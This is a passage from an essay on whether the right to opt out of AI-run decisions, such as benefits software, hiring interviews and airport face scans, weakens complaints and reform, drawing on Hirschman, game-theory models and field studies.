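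Few claimants feel any loyalty to benefits software, though some may feel loyal to the public service that uses it or to other claimants in the same position. A worker may also feel loyal to colleagues managed by the same program. Where these loyalties are weak and opting out takes one click, Hirschman's theory predicts that critics will leave quickly.

### How 40 departures can nearly halve the complaints

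An imaginary automated benefits system serves 1,000 people and receives 100 complaints a month. Fifty people file 60 of the complaints, perhaps because they know the rules well or have appealed before, and the other 950 file 40. The operator then lets anyone choose a caseworker instead of the software, and only 40 people do, all of them from the 50 frequent complainers. If each of the 50 complained equally often, those 40 accounted for 48 complaints. The monthly total therefore falls to 52, even though the software hasn't changed and the other 960 people are still subject to it.

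A manager who looked only at the total number of complaints might think the software had improved. Suppose the operator orders a review whenever it receives more than 80 complaints in a month. The total was above 80 before the opt-out but no longer is, so the operator won't order a review.

This example assumes that people who leave stop complaining about the software, that the operator responds to complaints, and that the people who remain don't start to complain more. The table shows how the number of complaints changes if the first or third assumption is wrong.

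| What people do after 40 opt out | Complaints a month | Does the operator order a review? |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 stop complaining, and nobody else changes | 52 | No |
| The 40 complain half as often as before, and nobody else changes | 76 | No |
| The 40 stop complaining, and the other 950 people complain twice as often | 92 | Yes |

Some people who opt out may go on complaining, out of principle or because a relative still depends on the software. People who have left a bad system may also feel safer criticising it. But most people probably complain less once the problem no longer affects them. In this example, even if those who opted out made half as many complaints as before, the total would be too low to trigger a review.

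The people who remain might complain more if they hear that a caseworker reversed a decision like theirs, since this would suggest that the software is at fault and that somebody can correct it. Departures and protests can grow together, as they did in East Germany in 1989. But these 950 people would have to file more than 68 complaints a month instead of 40 to trigger a review, an increase of over 70%, and they rarely complained before.

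The argument also assumes that the operator responds to complaints. If it would have ignored all 100, the fall to 52 makes no difference to reform, and the opt-out has at least helped 40 people.

An attentive operator could also count each opt-out as a complaint. It would then record 92 complaints in the month when the 40 people leave, and order a review. The next month it would record only 52, because people opt out once but can complain every month. If the first review fails to find the fault, the later figures will not prompt another.

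### A human alternative inside one institution

A claimant who chooses a caseworker stays with the same benefits office, unlike Hirschman's shippers and parents, who took their business elsewhere. The office loses no revenue, but if enough people opt out, it has to pay for more caseworkers, just as the lender has to pay for more loan officers. That gives it a reason to improve the software.

Suppose each of the 40 people needs one decision a month, and a caseworker's decision costs €30 more than the software's. The opt-out then costs the office €14,400 a year. If repairing the software cost €200,000, the office would need almost 14 years to recover the money, even if everyone returned to the software afterwards. Managers who wanted to avoid trouble would pay for the caseworkers and leave the fault in place for the other 960 people. If 400 people opted out, the extra cost would be €144,000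 a year, and the office could recover the cost of the repair in under 17 months.

An opt-out can push an operator to reform if many people use it, but if only a small group of persistent critics does, the operator can easily avoid reform. This is the main reason defenders of exit and Hirschman's followers can expect opposite results from the same right.

People who opt out can still complain to the institution, but their complaints may no longer be about the AI system. A claimant who has chosen a caseworker will notice long waits and lost documents more than errors in a program that no longer decides her case. The office might respond by hiring more caseworkers, which would help her but not those who still depend on the software.

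*No exit*, Asparouhova's essay on social media, suggests that people are so angry online partly because they can't realistically leave platforms such as Facebook and Twitter, and so turn to voice. Asparouhova recommends internal exits, such as private messages, smaller groups and blocking tools, which let people get away from one another while staying on the platform. This seems sensible when users are angry with each other, but when they are angry with the company, the same tools could calm a dispute that the company ought to settle.

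Asparouhova also worries that if influential users take their best conversations into private channels, the public part of a platform may come to resemble a poorly funded public school after the rich parents have left. She draws this analogy without measuring the effect. A platform has a commercial reason to keep such users, because they bring an audience, whereas a benefits office gains nothing from keeping its most articulate claimants.

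### How an operator can answer its critics

Suppose a newspaper reports that the software has been stopping payments to people with irregular wages. The operator replies that any claimant may ask for a caseworker. That may be true, but the operator hasn't explained why the software stopped the payments or said when anyone will correct it. Reporters and officials may still start asking whether the claimants knew about the caseworkers, and a claimant who never asked for one can seem partly to blame for her loss.

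The operator can also cite how few people opted out. In the imaginary system, it could announce that 96% of claimants use the software although all of them are free to refuse it. This would present people who had never heard of the caseworkers as willing users. The operator could also truthfully say that complaints have fallen by 48%, and most readers would have no way of knowing that the opt-out itself caused the fall.

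Adelman thinks something like this has happened in public life more broadly. He says politicians told people unhappy with a public school to start a charter school, and people who disliked public healthcare to use private insurance, while institutions found "artful ways to dodge their civic and public commitments". He doesn't demonstrate this, and public services have also got worse for reasons unrelated to exit, such as budget cuts.

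The operator's reply can reduce pressure even if it convinces nobody that the system is legitimate. A regulator with ten investigators may doubt that the opt-out works well and still send the investigators to a different agency, where people have no alternative. This is a reasonable use of scarce staff, but it leaves the fault in place for the 960 people.

### When a shared defect becomes a private preference

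An opt-out suits applicants who prefer a human decision as a matter of taste or conscience, because they haven't found anything that needs repair. When the software has a programming error, though, offering an opt-out treats the office's mistake as the applicant's preference about how to receive a service. Suppose the benefits software is written as if everyone is paid once a month. Someone paid every four weeks receives 13 payments a year, so in one month two payments arrive and the software records her income as having doubled. If she opts out, a caseworker calculates her benefit correctly, but if she complains and the office corrects the formula, the correction also helps everyone else paid every four weeks, including people who never noticed the mistake.

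Hirschman gives a reason to think this framing affects what people do. He expects buyers to choose another model if they find a car ugly, but to protest if they find it dangerous, because safety is a matter of public interest. Some people then find protest worthwhile in itself rather than a burden. Some claimants may campaign against a software error for the sake of others if they see it as a public wrong. Those who see only a choice between two ways of being served are more likely to pick one and take no further action.

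American universities faced a similar decision as shareholders around 1970. Investors who disliked a company's management had usually sold their shares. But when students and campaigners objected to pollution and racial discrimination, universities generally decided to keep their shares and use their votes to press for change. *The Ethical Investor*, a 1971 book that grew out of discussions at Yale, recommended selling only when other attempts to correct a serious wrong had failed. It warned that investors who sold might fall for "illusions about moral purity". A person who refuses automated decisions on principle could make the same mistake if she assumes that her refusal helps other claimants.

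Someone who opts out of a system is sometimes still affected by it. Hirschman pointed out that parents who leave a public school still live in a society that the school helps to educate. Similarly, someone who opts out of a benefits system still pays taxes towards it, and may have a neighbour who can't pay the rent because of its mistakes.

### People who have no leverage

All of this assumes that people who stay and complain can get something changed, and often they can't. A benefits office doesn't depend on its claimants for money, many of them are too worried about their next payment to organise a campaign, and politicians may see no votes in helping them. If the office would have ignored them anyway, the opt-out doesn't reduce their influence.

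Hirschman believed that people who have nowhere else to go can still have power, because they push especially hard for change from within. He cites the Americans furthest from the political centre, who had no other major party to join but still got Barry Goldwater nominated for president in 1964 and George McGovern in 1972. But party activists can vote for delegates and work for candidates, while claimants have no comparable way to put pressure on a benefits office.

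A survey that Hirschman discusses comes closer to the situation of claimants. In 1966, the political scientists Orbell and Uno asked residents of Columbus, Ohio, how they planned to respond to neighbourhood problems. Black residents, whom segregation often prevented from moving, were more likely to choose political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas. This supports the idea that people who can't leave speak up more, but the survey recorded what residents intended to do and couldn't establish whether the city responded.

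Hirschman accepted that exit is sometimes necessary. He thought an organisation needs at least some exit and some voice to find out how it is doing, and that complaints have more force when the people making them could leave. Adelman traces part of this idea to the eighteenth-century economist James Steuart, who noticed that European rulers treated bankers better once the bankers could move their money abroad. Hirschman also knew from experience that voice can be hopeless. He left Germany in 1933, aged 17, when the Nazis took power.

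Keeping people in a bad system because they are good at complaining about it also raises a moral problem. If the imaginary benefits office abolished its opt-out, the 40 people who had left would have to live with the software's mistakes, without having agreed to, so that the other 960 might eventually get a better program. A claimant whose payment the software has wrongly stopped may need a caseworker this week to avoid losing her home, and a reform next year would come too late.

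## The case for joining the right to leave to a right to be heard

A claimant who needs a caseworker this week should not have to wait for better software, but her complaint could help the people who still depend on it. One response is to keep the opt-out and require the institution to find out why people leave and act on what it learns. On this view, a right to leave supports an institution's legitimacy only if people also have a way to be heard. Supporters add that complaints work better when the people making them could leave.

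### When a threat to leave makes a complaint work

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) models Hirschman's ideas as a game between a citizen and a government. The game can also describe a person and an institution that uses software to decide her case.

It starts after the institution has taken something worth 1 from her, for example by cutting a payment. She can leave, stay silent or complain. Leaving is worth E to her, which is negative if leaving would make her worse off than accepting the loss. Complaining lowers her payoff by c, because it takes time and effort and carries risk. Her staying is worth L to the institution. If she complains, the institution can give back what it took or ignore her. If it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave.

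| What happens | The person gets | The institution gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| She complains and the institution gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She complains, the institution ignores her, and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She complains, the institution ignores her, and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

The game can be solved backward, starting with her choice after the institution has ignored her. By then she cannot recover c, so she leaves if E is above 0 and otherwise stays. If the institution expects her to stay, it ignores her, because it then gets 1 + L, while giving way would get it only L. If it expects her to leave, ignoring her gets it only 1, so it gives way only if L is above 1. A complaint therefore succeeds only if she would leave when ignored and the institution would rather return what it took than lose her.

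Suppose complaining costs 0.2:

- If E is 0.3 and L is 2, she complains and wins. She ends up with 0.8, compared with 0.3 for leaving. The institution gives way because it gets 2 by doing so and only 1 if she goes.
- If E is 0.3 and L is 0.5, she leaves silently. The institution would ignore a complaint, which would leave her with 0.1 after she left anyway, so she does better to go at once and get 0.3.
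- If E is −0.5, she stays silent, whatever the value of L. The institution knows she won't leave, so complaining would only cost her 0.2.

In their model, Clark and colleagues use "loyalty" to describe people who stay and keep silent because they are powerless to do anything else, not because they feel attached.

An exit can also be too good for this purpose. If E is 0.9, she leaves even though a complaint would succeed, because winning would bring her only 0.8. This is Hirschman's worry about parents who could have forced a school to improve but moved their children instead. Making complaints easier helps. If complaining took only 0.05 off her payoff, winning would bring her 0.95, and she would complain.

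Making it easier to complain also helps when she doesn't know how much the institution needs her. Clark and colleagues add this uncertainty to explain why people sometimes complain without success. With E at 0.3 and c at 0.2, complaining is worthwhile only if she thinks the institution is at least 29% likely to give way. If c falls to 0.05, a chance of just over 7% is enough. An institution with an easy complaints procedure would hear from many people who would otherwise have left without explaining why.

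### Platforms and benefits offices

A new online marketplace that is short of sellers fits the numbers for which the person complains and wins, because the sellers can go elsewhere and the marketplace needs them more than it needs the extra fee it has just imposed. But L measures what an institution would lose if a particular person or group left. A platform with a billion users may value its most popular performers at 2 and an ordinary user at almost nothing, so the ordinary user will leave silently or put up with the change.

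A benefits office that saves money when a claimant gives up has no reason to value her staying. Clark and colleagues assume that L, the value of her staying, is always above 0, but for this office it could be negative. If L is −0.5, the office gets −0.5 by giving way, 0.5 by ignoring her if she stays, and 1 if she leaves, so it ignores her whether she would stay or leave. A claimant with other income then leaves without complaining, while one who needs the payment for her rent stays and says nothing.

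A right to a caseworker changes these incentives. Suppose the software underpays a claimant by €20 a month, and a caseworker who would calculate the payment correctly costs €30 a month more than the software. If the claimant switches to the caseworker, the office spends an extra €50 a month. If it corrects her payment and she stays with the software, it spends only an extra €20. The office now has some financial reason to act on her complaint, whereas it would have saved money if her only alternative had been to stop claiming. This is probably the best argument for combining an opt-out with a right to complain in a public service. Its weakness is that the office may correct her payment by hand and leave the formula unchanged for everyone else.

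A longer version of the game also shows why silence is hard to interpret. In this version, the institution first decides whether to take anything. If it depends on people who could leave, it takes nothing from them, and they never need to complain. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, an inconspicuous family who reportedly controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s. A group that never complains may be satisfied, powerful or helpless, so an operator that reports few complaints has not shown which of these is true.

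This kind of power is different from legitimacy. Clark and colleagues point out that a person may have lost an unfair advantage, in which case it may be right to ignore her complaint. If a lender exempts its most profitable customers from a fair rule because they threaten to leave, it has responded to them but has not become more legitimate.

### Complaints that work without a threat to leave

CK could not threaten to leave when she challenged Dun & Bradstreet, because the phone company had already turned her away. She won her right to an explanation because a court could compel Dun & Bradstreet to give one. The game has no court, but one is easy to add. If the institution were fined 1.5 for ignoring a justified complaint, it would get L − 0.5 by ignoring the person and L by giving way, so it would give way even to someone with nowhere else to go. Enforceable legal rights can therefore have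 the effect that Clark and colleagues attribute to the threat of leaving.

Their definition of exit also makes exit look more necessary than it is. They count voting against a government as exit because the voter withdraws support, whereas Hirschman counted taking part in elections as voice. A claimant who can't give up her benefits but can vote against the minister responsible has no exit in the ordinary sense, but she still has some power.

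In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa objects that the model also leaves out how people come to act together and what an institution learns from their complaints. His example is a dictator who wants to raise the price of water fivefold. Nobody can give up water, so the increase may drive people to organise. A cautious dictator would double the price, then triple it, and stop at the first signs of unrest. These early protests work by showing him how far he can go. In a democracy, the two sides often also share interests. Managers of a benefits office may not know that their software misreads four-weekly wages and may be glad to find out.

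Schoppa concludes that institutions respond best when leaving is either almost effortless or almost impossible. Between these extremes, leaving is too hard for people to put pressure on managers that way, but easy enough that they don't organise. An opt-out that means waiting three weeks for a caseworker could fall into this middle range. His predictions come from theory, and he calls for experiments to test them. He also assumes that complaining takes the same effort however easy it is to leave. If people could complain to managers through the opt-out form with no extra effort, those in the middle range might speak up more than he predicts.

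### Exit for people whom nobody hears

Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, argues that the ability to leave should be as central to the design of democracy as votes and voice, though democratic theorists have often treated it as belonging in markets. Democracy, in his view, means including people in decisions that may affect them, and the ability to leave can give people who have no voice a form of power that is effective and easy to use. He also expects exit to "induce voice", because leaders have a reason to listen to people who might leave.

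Warren's argument depends partly on scale, as Schoppa explains. Everyone can speak at a small town assembly, but getting a hearing from a large bureaucracy takes education, organisation and time, and officials listen most to the groups they deal with regularly. People without these resources usually stay silent. Warren therefore wants governments to provide ways to leave, such as a voucher any parent can use to pay for a different school. In an automated benefits system, the equivalent would be a caseworker whom any claimant could reach free of charge, without knowing which law to cite.

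Schoppa doubts that such exits would force services to improve. No healthcare provider depends much on any one subscriber, especially if someone else takes their place, and many areas have few hospitals or schools to choose from. In the game, a voucher raises E for everyone but may leave L too low to matter. A caseworker paid for by the office raises both E and L, because each departure costs the office money.

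Other theorists also combine exit with voice. Taylor (2016) discusses the republican idea that power is arbitrary unless it follows the public's interests and ideas. On this account, free speech, petitions and votes are necessary for controlling such power but not sufficient. In *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason*, Vallier (2018) proposes letting citizens leave legal orders they think nobody could justify to them, because leaving sometimes puts more pressure on a state than deliberation does. Hills and Qiao (2017) conclude that exit can complement voice but not replace it in China, where citizens can't vote local officials out. They compare the Chinese bureaucracy's system for promoting and replacing local officials to local elections in the United States. If they are right, departures may matter most when somebody can replace the managers.

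### Resistance at low personal cost

Lazar denies that people authorise an institution by not leaving it, but he thinks that not resisting it implies some endorsement if they could have resisted "without high personal cost". When the stakes are fairly high, he argues, anyone who governs with authority must let people resist, both informally and through elections and other formal channels. Resistance also gives people direct influence over their community's direction, whereas leaving influences it only through the threat of losing members.

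Laws are fairly easy to resist because they depend on people choosing to obey. Someone can break a law in public, explain why, and invite others to join in. Software can make the forbidden act impossible, or detect and punish it every time, and people may not know there is a rule. Lazar calls law's openness to resistance an accidental virtue, a moral benefit that arises from how a practice happens to work. Software designers have to build that openness in deliberately.

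A benefits office could continue to pay a disputed amount while it examines an objection. If it stops the payment first, a claimant who objects may fall behind on her rent while she waits, and her neighbours may decide not to object. Lazar distinguishes resisting a particular decision from resisting the institution's right to make decisions at all. A claimant could object to the cut and still accept that the office has authority over benefits.

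His inference from people's failure to resist is open to some of the same objections as tacit consent. For silence to count as endorsement, people must know that they can object, have time to do it, and have some hope of success. In the game, a person who is sure that the institution will ignore her stays silent even if complaining lowers her payoff by only 0.01. Silence therefore doesn't show endorsement just because resisting is easy, and an institution that relies on this argument should also be able to show that objections sometimes change its rules.

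### Voice with a binding result

*Effective Voice*, by Seth Frey and Nathan Schneider, distinguishes affective voice, such as debate, which tries to move or persuade people, from effective voice, such as a vote, which produces a binding result through a transparent process. Members of online communities can debate endlessly but can rarely vote a moderator out. Affective voice sometimes works, though. A concerted revolt by Reddit moderators once helped force out the company's chief executive.

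Frey and Schneider compare buttons for liking posts and muting users to pressure valves. Muting someone changes what one user sees but leaves the community as it was. Opting out of an AI-run system can work similarly. A successful appeal to a human is binding, but usually only for the person who appealed. People need some collective form of effective voice to change the formula for everyone.

Their suggestions include elections for administrators, rules that bind administrators too, and petitions that take effect once enough people sign. They see these as experiments. Transparent procedures may invite manipulation, and many users may not want the work of governing the places where they spend time online.

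### Recording why people opt out

The simplest way to join exit to voice is to ask people why they are leaving and answer them. Montanaro's *Discursive Exit* explains the theory behind this, using the example of women who refused to join the Women's March and rejected its claim to represent a united movement. People who leave this way state their reasons and demand a response, so leaving is also a form of voice.

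Suppose 25 of the 40 people who opt out of a benefits system write that it misread their four-weekly pay. The office can then check how the system handles that pay, which it would not know to do from the number of opt-outs alone. Asking people why they opted out would take very little effort, but answering must be optional. If people had to give a reason before they could get a caseworker, those who find writing difficult might give up. A fixed list of reasons would make the answers easier to count, though an office could leave out reasons it did not want to hear.

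Joining the two rights is still a proposal. Section 7221 of California's regulations requires businesses to accept opt-outs, but businesses don't have to ask for reasons or reply to them. The rule for American federal agencies comes close, because they must seek feedback from people who use their high-impact AI, but they no longer have to offer an opt-out.

### Publishing counts and outcomes

This design partly exists, since California's largest businesses will have to publish how many opt-out requests they receive. The count alone is weak evidence of how good a system is, because few people will opt out of a terrible system if they expect the alternative to be worse.

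A more useful proposal would have operators also publish how often human staff decide differently from the software. Suppose caseworkers change the payments of 24 of the 40 people who opted out. That would be good evidence of a fault that could also affect the other 960 claimants. The office would need to compare each person's first human decision with their last automated one, because running the software on people who opted out would override their choice. The figure would overstate the error rate for the remaining claimants, since people with a wrong payment have more reason to opt out.

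### A review at a threshold

An institution can ignore a published figure, so another design obliges it to act when the figure reaches a certain level. Similarly, Madrid's city council must consider any political proposal on its CONSUL platform that 1% of the population supports, according to *Effective Voice*, though it doesn't have to adopt it. Facebook tried a much higher threshold in 2009, when it let users vote on a change to its policies. The result would have been binding if 30% of active users, about 60 million people, had taken part, but about 600,000 did.

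A threshold for opt-outs from automated decisions is still a proposal, and its effect would depend on details such as how opt-outs are counted. In the imaginary benefits system, 40 departures took monthly complaints below the 80 needed for a review, and counting each opt-out once as a complaint raised the total for only a month. The office could instead count everyone who has opted out because of a reported fault for as long as they stay out. If all 40 had reported a fault, the total would stay at 92 until the office repaired the software or persuaded them to return.

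A single threshold for the whole system could still miss faults that affect a small group. If 30 of the 1,000 claimants are paid every four weeks, all 30 could opt out without triggering a review under a rule that requires 5% to leave. A rule that triggers a review when ten people report the same fault would help them. But a low threshold lets a small campaign force repeated reviews of a system that works well, so the office would need some way to reject reports of faults it has already investigated.

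### Opting out together

People could also opt out through a union or another agent. California already lets consumers authorise someone else to submit requests for them, but a collective opt-out, in which a union negotiates for its members, is still only a proposal. California's exemptions for allocating work and setting pay would also prevent workers from using the regulations where a union might be most useful.

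Acting together does not always give people more leverage. Suppose a new pay formula saves a delivery company €100 a month on each rider, and the company loses €50 a month for each rider who leaves. If 500 riders threaten to leave together, the company stands to lose €25,000 a month, but restoring their pay would cost it €50,000 a month, so it ignores them as it would have ignored one rider. Acting together helps if the company can't replace 500 riders at once, because it then loses more from each departure. It also helps if the remedy has a fixed cost, like the benefits office's €200,000 repair, which made financial sense only if many people opted out.

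A union can also spread the burden of a complaint over its members and promise that they will return if the company corrects the fault. An individual who opts out silently makes no such offer. But some members may prefer the software, and the union should not be able to opt them out without asking. Frey and Schneider describe a voting system called liquid democracy, in which people can vote on a subject themselves or delegate their vote to someone they trust. A union's authority to opt members out could work similarly, with each member free to decide differently.

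### A say for people who have left

Another proposal is that the 40 people who switched to caseworkers could keep the right to complain about the software, give evidence to a review and sit on a panel of claimants. This fits Warren's principle that people should have a part in decisions that may affect them, because someone who has opted out may later return to the software or have relatives who use it. It would also keep the most experienced complainers in contact with the managers after switching had solved their own problem.

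Their knowledge would go out of date, though. After a year with a caseworker, a former user might still be campaigning against an error the office corrected months ago. The 960 people who stayed might also want different things, such as faster decisions, and could reasonably object if former users held most of the seats. Former users probably need a right to speak and receive an answer more than a controlling vote.

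### What the duties would cost

Defenders of exit can object that these duties would lead companies to offer fewer exits. In the benefits example, caseworkers for the 40 people who opt out cost an extra €1,200 a month. If recording reasons, publishing figures and holding reviews added another €4,000, the monthly cost per person would rise from €30 to €130. A Californian business could avoid these costs by offering an appeal instead of an opt-out, and a lender without that choice might stop making small loans.

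This is a serious objection to the expensive designs, especially for small operators, but a much weaker one to an optional question on a form. Lawmakers could require independent reviews only of large operators and impose the same duties on appeals, so that a business could not avoid them by choosing an appeal. Defenders of exit may still doubt that the effort is worthwhile. Somin's complaint that a single vote rarely changes anything also applies to Facebook's 2009 vote, and he would presumably rather make it easier for people to find another provider.

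### Who would still be in charge

Critics of exit can make the opposite objection, that all five designs leave the operator in control. The operator could write the list of reasons, set the threshold, appoint the reviewers and then decide that the software needs no changes. It could meet every duty and still leave people to choose between accepting the system as it is and leaving. Such a procedure might even make it easier to use the opt-out to launder legitimacy, because the operator could point to a review as well as an exit.

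A regulator could reduce this danger by setting the threshold, appointing an outside reviewer and requiring the operator to suspend a faulty rule until it is repaired. The review would then be a form of effective voice. But Lazar doubts that regulation, even when backed by a democratic state, can give a company full authority to govern its users. Many users of a global platform live in countries that had no part in making the rules. He thinks that where a service pervades people's lives, the people it governs should authorise it themselves. The difficulty is smaller for a national benefits office, because most claimants can vote for the government that runs it.

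These designs also depend on people to act, and a claimant who is ill or doesn't know that software decided her case may not. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) proposes a duty that would protect her anyway. Before applying a data-driven rule to her, a decision-maker would have to take care to rule out the possibility that it does not suit her. The care required would depend on how far the rule takes account of her circumstances, how uncertain its result is and how much harm a mistake would do. Where the harm could be serious, the decision-maker would have to start by presuming that she is an exception.

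Under this duty, the benefits office would have to check how often a claimant is paid before it cut her payment, whether or not she complained. The duty would not give her any say over the rules, and it would be hard to carry out without help from claimants because, as Cen and Raghavan acknowledge, a decision-maker usually can't know in advance who the exceptions are. The office could learn which circumstances to check from the reasons people gave for opting out, and it would have few other ways to find out.

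## Who opts out, and who cannot

In the imaginary benefits office, all 40 people who opted out were frequent complainers. Hirschman's worry about reform depends on whether the people who opt out in practice also tend to be the ones who complain. The argument from consent depends on whether the people who stayed knew they could opt out. Researchers have seldom checked either for an AI-run system. The best study of people choosing between AI and a human concerns job interviews in the Philippines. Much of the other evidence comes from health records, advertising and official letters, where no software decides anyone's case.

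### A choice of interviewer

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff for large American and European clients. Between March and June 2025 they randomly assigned 67,056 job applications to three groups. A human recruiter interviewed the first group (13,557 applications), an AI voice agent interviewed the second by phone (40,103), and applicants in the third (13,396) could choose either interviewer.

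The AI only asked the questions. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the results of a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer. Applicants who chose a human interviewer were therefore refusing to be interviewed by software, which is a smaller objection than refusing to let software decide whether to hire them.

About 78% of applicants who made a choice chose the AI interviewer. The share was 82% among those who applied online and 69% among those who walked into a recruitment centre. But the company had made the AI interview easier to book. It told applicants that they could schedule an AI interview whenever it suited them, but that an interview with a human would depend on the recruiter's availability. If applicants didn't answer the invitation, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked, and then asked which interviewer they wanted. An applicant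 who needed a job quickly had a reason to choose the AI regardless of what she thought of it.

A small survey suggests that many applicants chose an AI interviewer even though they expected AI to affect them badly at work. Fewer than 200 of the applicants given a choice of interviewer answered the question about AI's effects. Of those who expected bad effects, 65% had chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 77% of those who expected to benefit.

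The applicants who chose a human did slightly better on the tests, averaging 3.37 out of 6 in English and 49.8 out of 100 in the analytical test, against 3.14 and 47.5 for those who chose the AI. This is roughly what Hirschman would expect, since stronger applicants were more likely to avoid the AI. But only about 3,400 people in the choice group reached the tests, and the interview may have affected who dropped out. Jabarian and Henkel also compared people who chose an interviewer with people assigned the same kind. Three of the four differences in scores stopped being statistically significant once they controlled for other characteristics.

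### What refusing the AI may have cost

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a human, a relative difference of 12%. More of the AI group also started the job (6.62% against 5.63%) and were still in it a month later (5.42% against 4.62%). In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

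These figures compare the two groups that had no choice. They don't show that the 22% who asked for a human were worse off for it, because those applicants differed from the rest and might have done badly with the AI. The totals in the 2025 paper imply that about 9.2% of all applicants given a choice received an offer, a rate between those of the other two groups.

If the average result holds for the applicants who asked for a human interviewer, their choice slightly lowered their chance of a job. They could hardly have known this. Just under half of the company's own recruiters expected no difference, and those who expected one were more than twice as likely to predict fewer offers after AI interviews as to predict more.

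A choice can also count against the person who makes it. In a second paper on the experiment, summarised in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi model an employer who can treat the choice of interviewer as information about the applicant. If the employer ignores the choice, applicants gain, because each can pick the format that shows them at their best. If the employer takes it into account, strong applicants gain and weak ones do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. Weak applicants do worse even when everyone knows how the employer uses the choice.

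This result comes from a model based on the experiment, and the researchers did not observe employers doing it. In the online part of the experiment, recruiters could not see whether an applicant had chosen the AI or been assigned to it. But a lender could easily do something similar. If borrowers with irregular incomes ask for a loan officer more often than others do, the lender might start to treat the request as a sign of risk, which would give a borrower with a steady income a reason not to ask. A law could forbid the inference, but it would be hard to enforce, because a loan officer who receives such a file knows that the applicant refused the software.

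### When jobseekers learn that AI is involved

People can also respond to AI by staying away. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment in which researchers randomly varied what they told 4,562 jobseekers about how a service would match them with employers. Jobseekers told that AI was involved were about a quarter less likely to participate than those told that humans did the matching. Those told nothing about the method participated about as often as those told that humans did it.

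An operator that wants few people to opt out therefore has a reason not to publicize the option. If this result carries over to lending, fewer applicants would opt out if a lender buried its notice than if it displayed the notice clearly.

The jobseekers who stayed away did not necessarily object to AI. The study examined how AI changes people's expectations of competition, and someone may decide not to apply because she thinks the software will bring in more rivals. An experiment reported in *Better Together* (2025) shows more clearly that a high exit rate can have other causes. Employers with real vacancies invited applicants to an AI interview, and only about 25% completed it. The paper attributes this to the interview's length of 30 to 40 minutes. Many of the other 75% might have skipped a human interview of the same length, so the figure does not show how many applicants refused to deal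 with AI.

### Refusing the face scan at the airport

At many American airports, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses software to compare travellers' faces with the photos on their identity documents. Travellers can refuse, and an officer then checks the document by eye. In *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*, Miller (2026) confirmed at the end of November 2026 that travellers could still refuse, almost certainly without serious consequences. Face matching is AI, but it settles a much narrower question than a credit score does.

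Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025) wrote *Comply to Fly?* for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harms from AI and wants the TSA to stop its face scans. To study how opting out of the scans works for travellers, they analysed 420 survey responses about trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. Of the 411 travellers who said clearly whether they had asked to opt out, 237 had. Of these, 195 succeeded, 29 failed, and 13 could not tell.

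The other 174 did not ask, and the survey recorded why:

| Reason for not asking to opt out | Travellers |
|---|---|
| Did not know it was possible | 83 |
| The camera scanned them before they could ask | 48 |
| Felt uncomfortable or feared the consequences | 35 |
| Simply answered that they had not asked | 8 |

If the TSA counted only refusals, it would record all 174 people as having gone along with the scan. At most eight of them seem to have known they could refuse, had the chance, and been content not to.

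The survey can't show how common any of this is among all travellers. The League recruited respondents through its own website, newsletters and social media while also telling people about the right to opt out, which probably explains why more than half had tried to use it. People who don't mind the scan had little reason to fill in the form, so the count of eight is surely too low. However, these respondents had probably heard more about the opt-out than most travellers, and 83 of them still had not known about it at the checkpoint.

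More than half of the 420 people did not see a sign about opting out, and nearly half of those who saw one said they hadn't received clear information about the programme. Only four reported that an officer had asked for their consent. Another 23 said that officers had given them false information, for example that the scan was compulsory or that refusing would put them on a list.

How hard it was to refuse depended heavily on the officer. Two respondents described opting out in Las Vegas in March 2025. One told the officer that the scan was optional, and the officer checked the licence and waved the traveller through. The other waited about ten minutes while an officer closed her lane, took the documents away, examined them at length and suggested accepting the photo next time. Both opted out successfully, but the second traveller is less likely to find it easy to refuse again.

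Official complaints were a poor guide to how many travellers objected to facial recognition. The TSA received 97 complaints that mentioned it between May 2023 and February 2024, when the agency was receiving about 2,000 reports of all kinds a day. Its complaint form had no category for facial recognition, so travellers who wanted to object had to file the complaint under another heading.

### Refusing to share health records in England

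Since 2018, the National Data Opt-out has let patients in England stop the National Health Service (NHS) from using their confidential information for research and planning. It does not concern automated decisions, and a patient who opts out gets the same treatment from the same doctor. The case is useful here because patients give up so little by opting out, and because the NHS publishes much better figures than any operator of an AI system does.

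As of 31 May 2026, 5.62% of patients had opted out, according to Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, the website of a regular survey. In the survey, 27% of people thought they had opted out, 36% did not know they could, and 21% were unsure. Some of the 27% may have been thinking of a separate opt-out that patients register with their family doctor, but most were probably mistaken.

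If each person gave only one of these answers, the remaining 16% or so presumably knew about the opt-out and had decided against it. A health minister could truthfully announce that 94% of patients had not opted out, but the survey suggests that most of them had not knowingly stayed in.

The rate had been much lower until the summer of 2021, when the government planned to gather patients' records from family doctors into a central database and set a deadline for objecting. Using weekly official figures, Tazare (2024), in *NHS national data opt outs*, found that about 1.3 million people opted out in June 2021, and the rate rose from 2.8% to 5.0%. Large numbers of Australians had left their national health record after a similar controversy in 2018.

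Many of those 1.3 million people had probably never considered the matter before June. They learned from the publicity that they had a choice, and the deadline gave them a reason to decide right away. Others may have accepted the earlier uses of their records but objected to this new one. In either case, the fact that they had not opted out by May did not show that they agreed to what was proposed in June.

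The rate rose more steeply among women, from 3.0% to 5.5%, than among men, from 2.5% to 4.4%. It more than doubled among people in their forties, from 2.9% to 6.0%. It also varied a good deal between areas, but Tazare found that deprivation did not clearly explain why. This counts against the idea that only the well-off opt out, but doesn't rule it out for individuals, since a prosperous person may live in a poor area.

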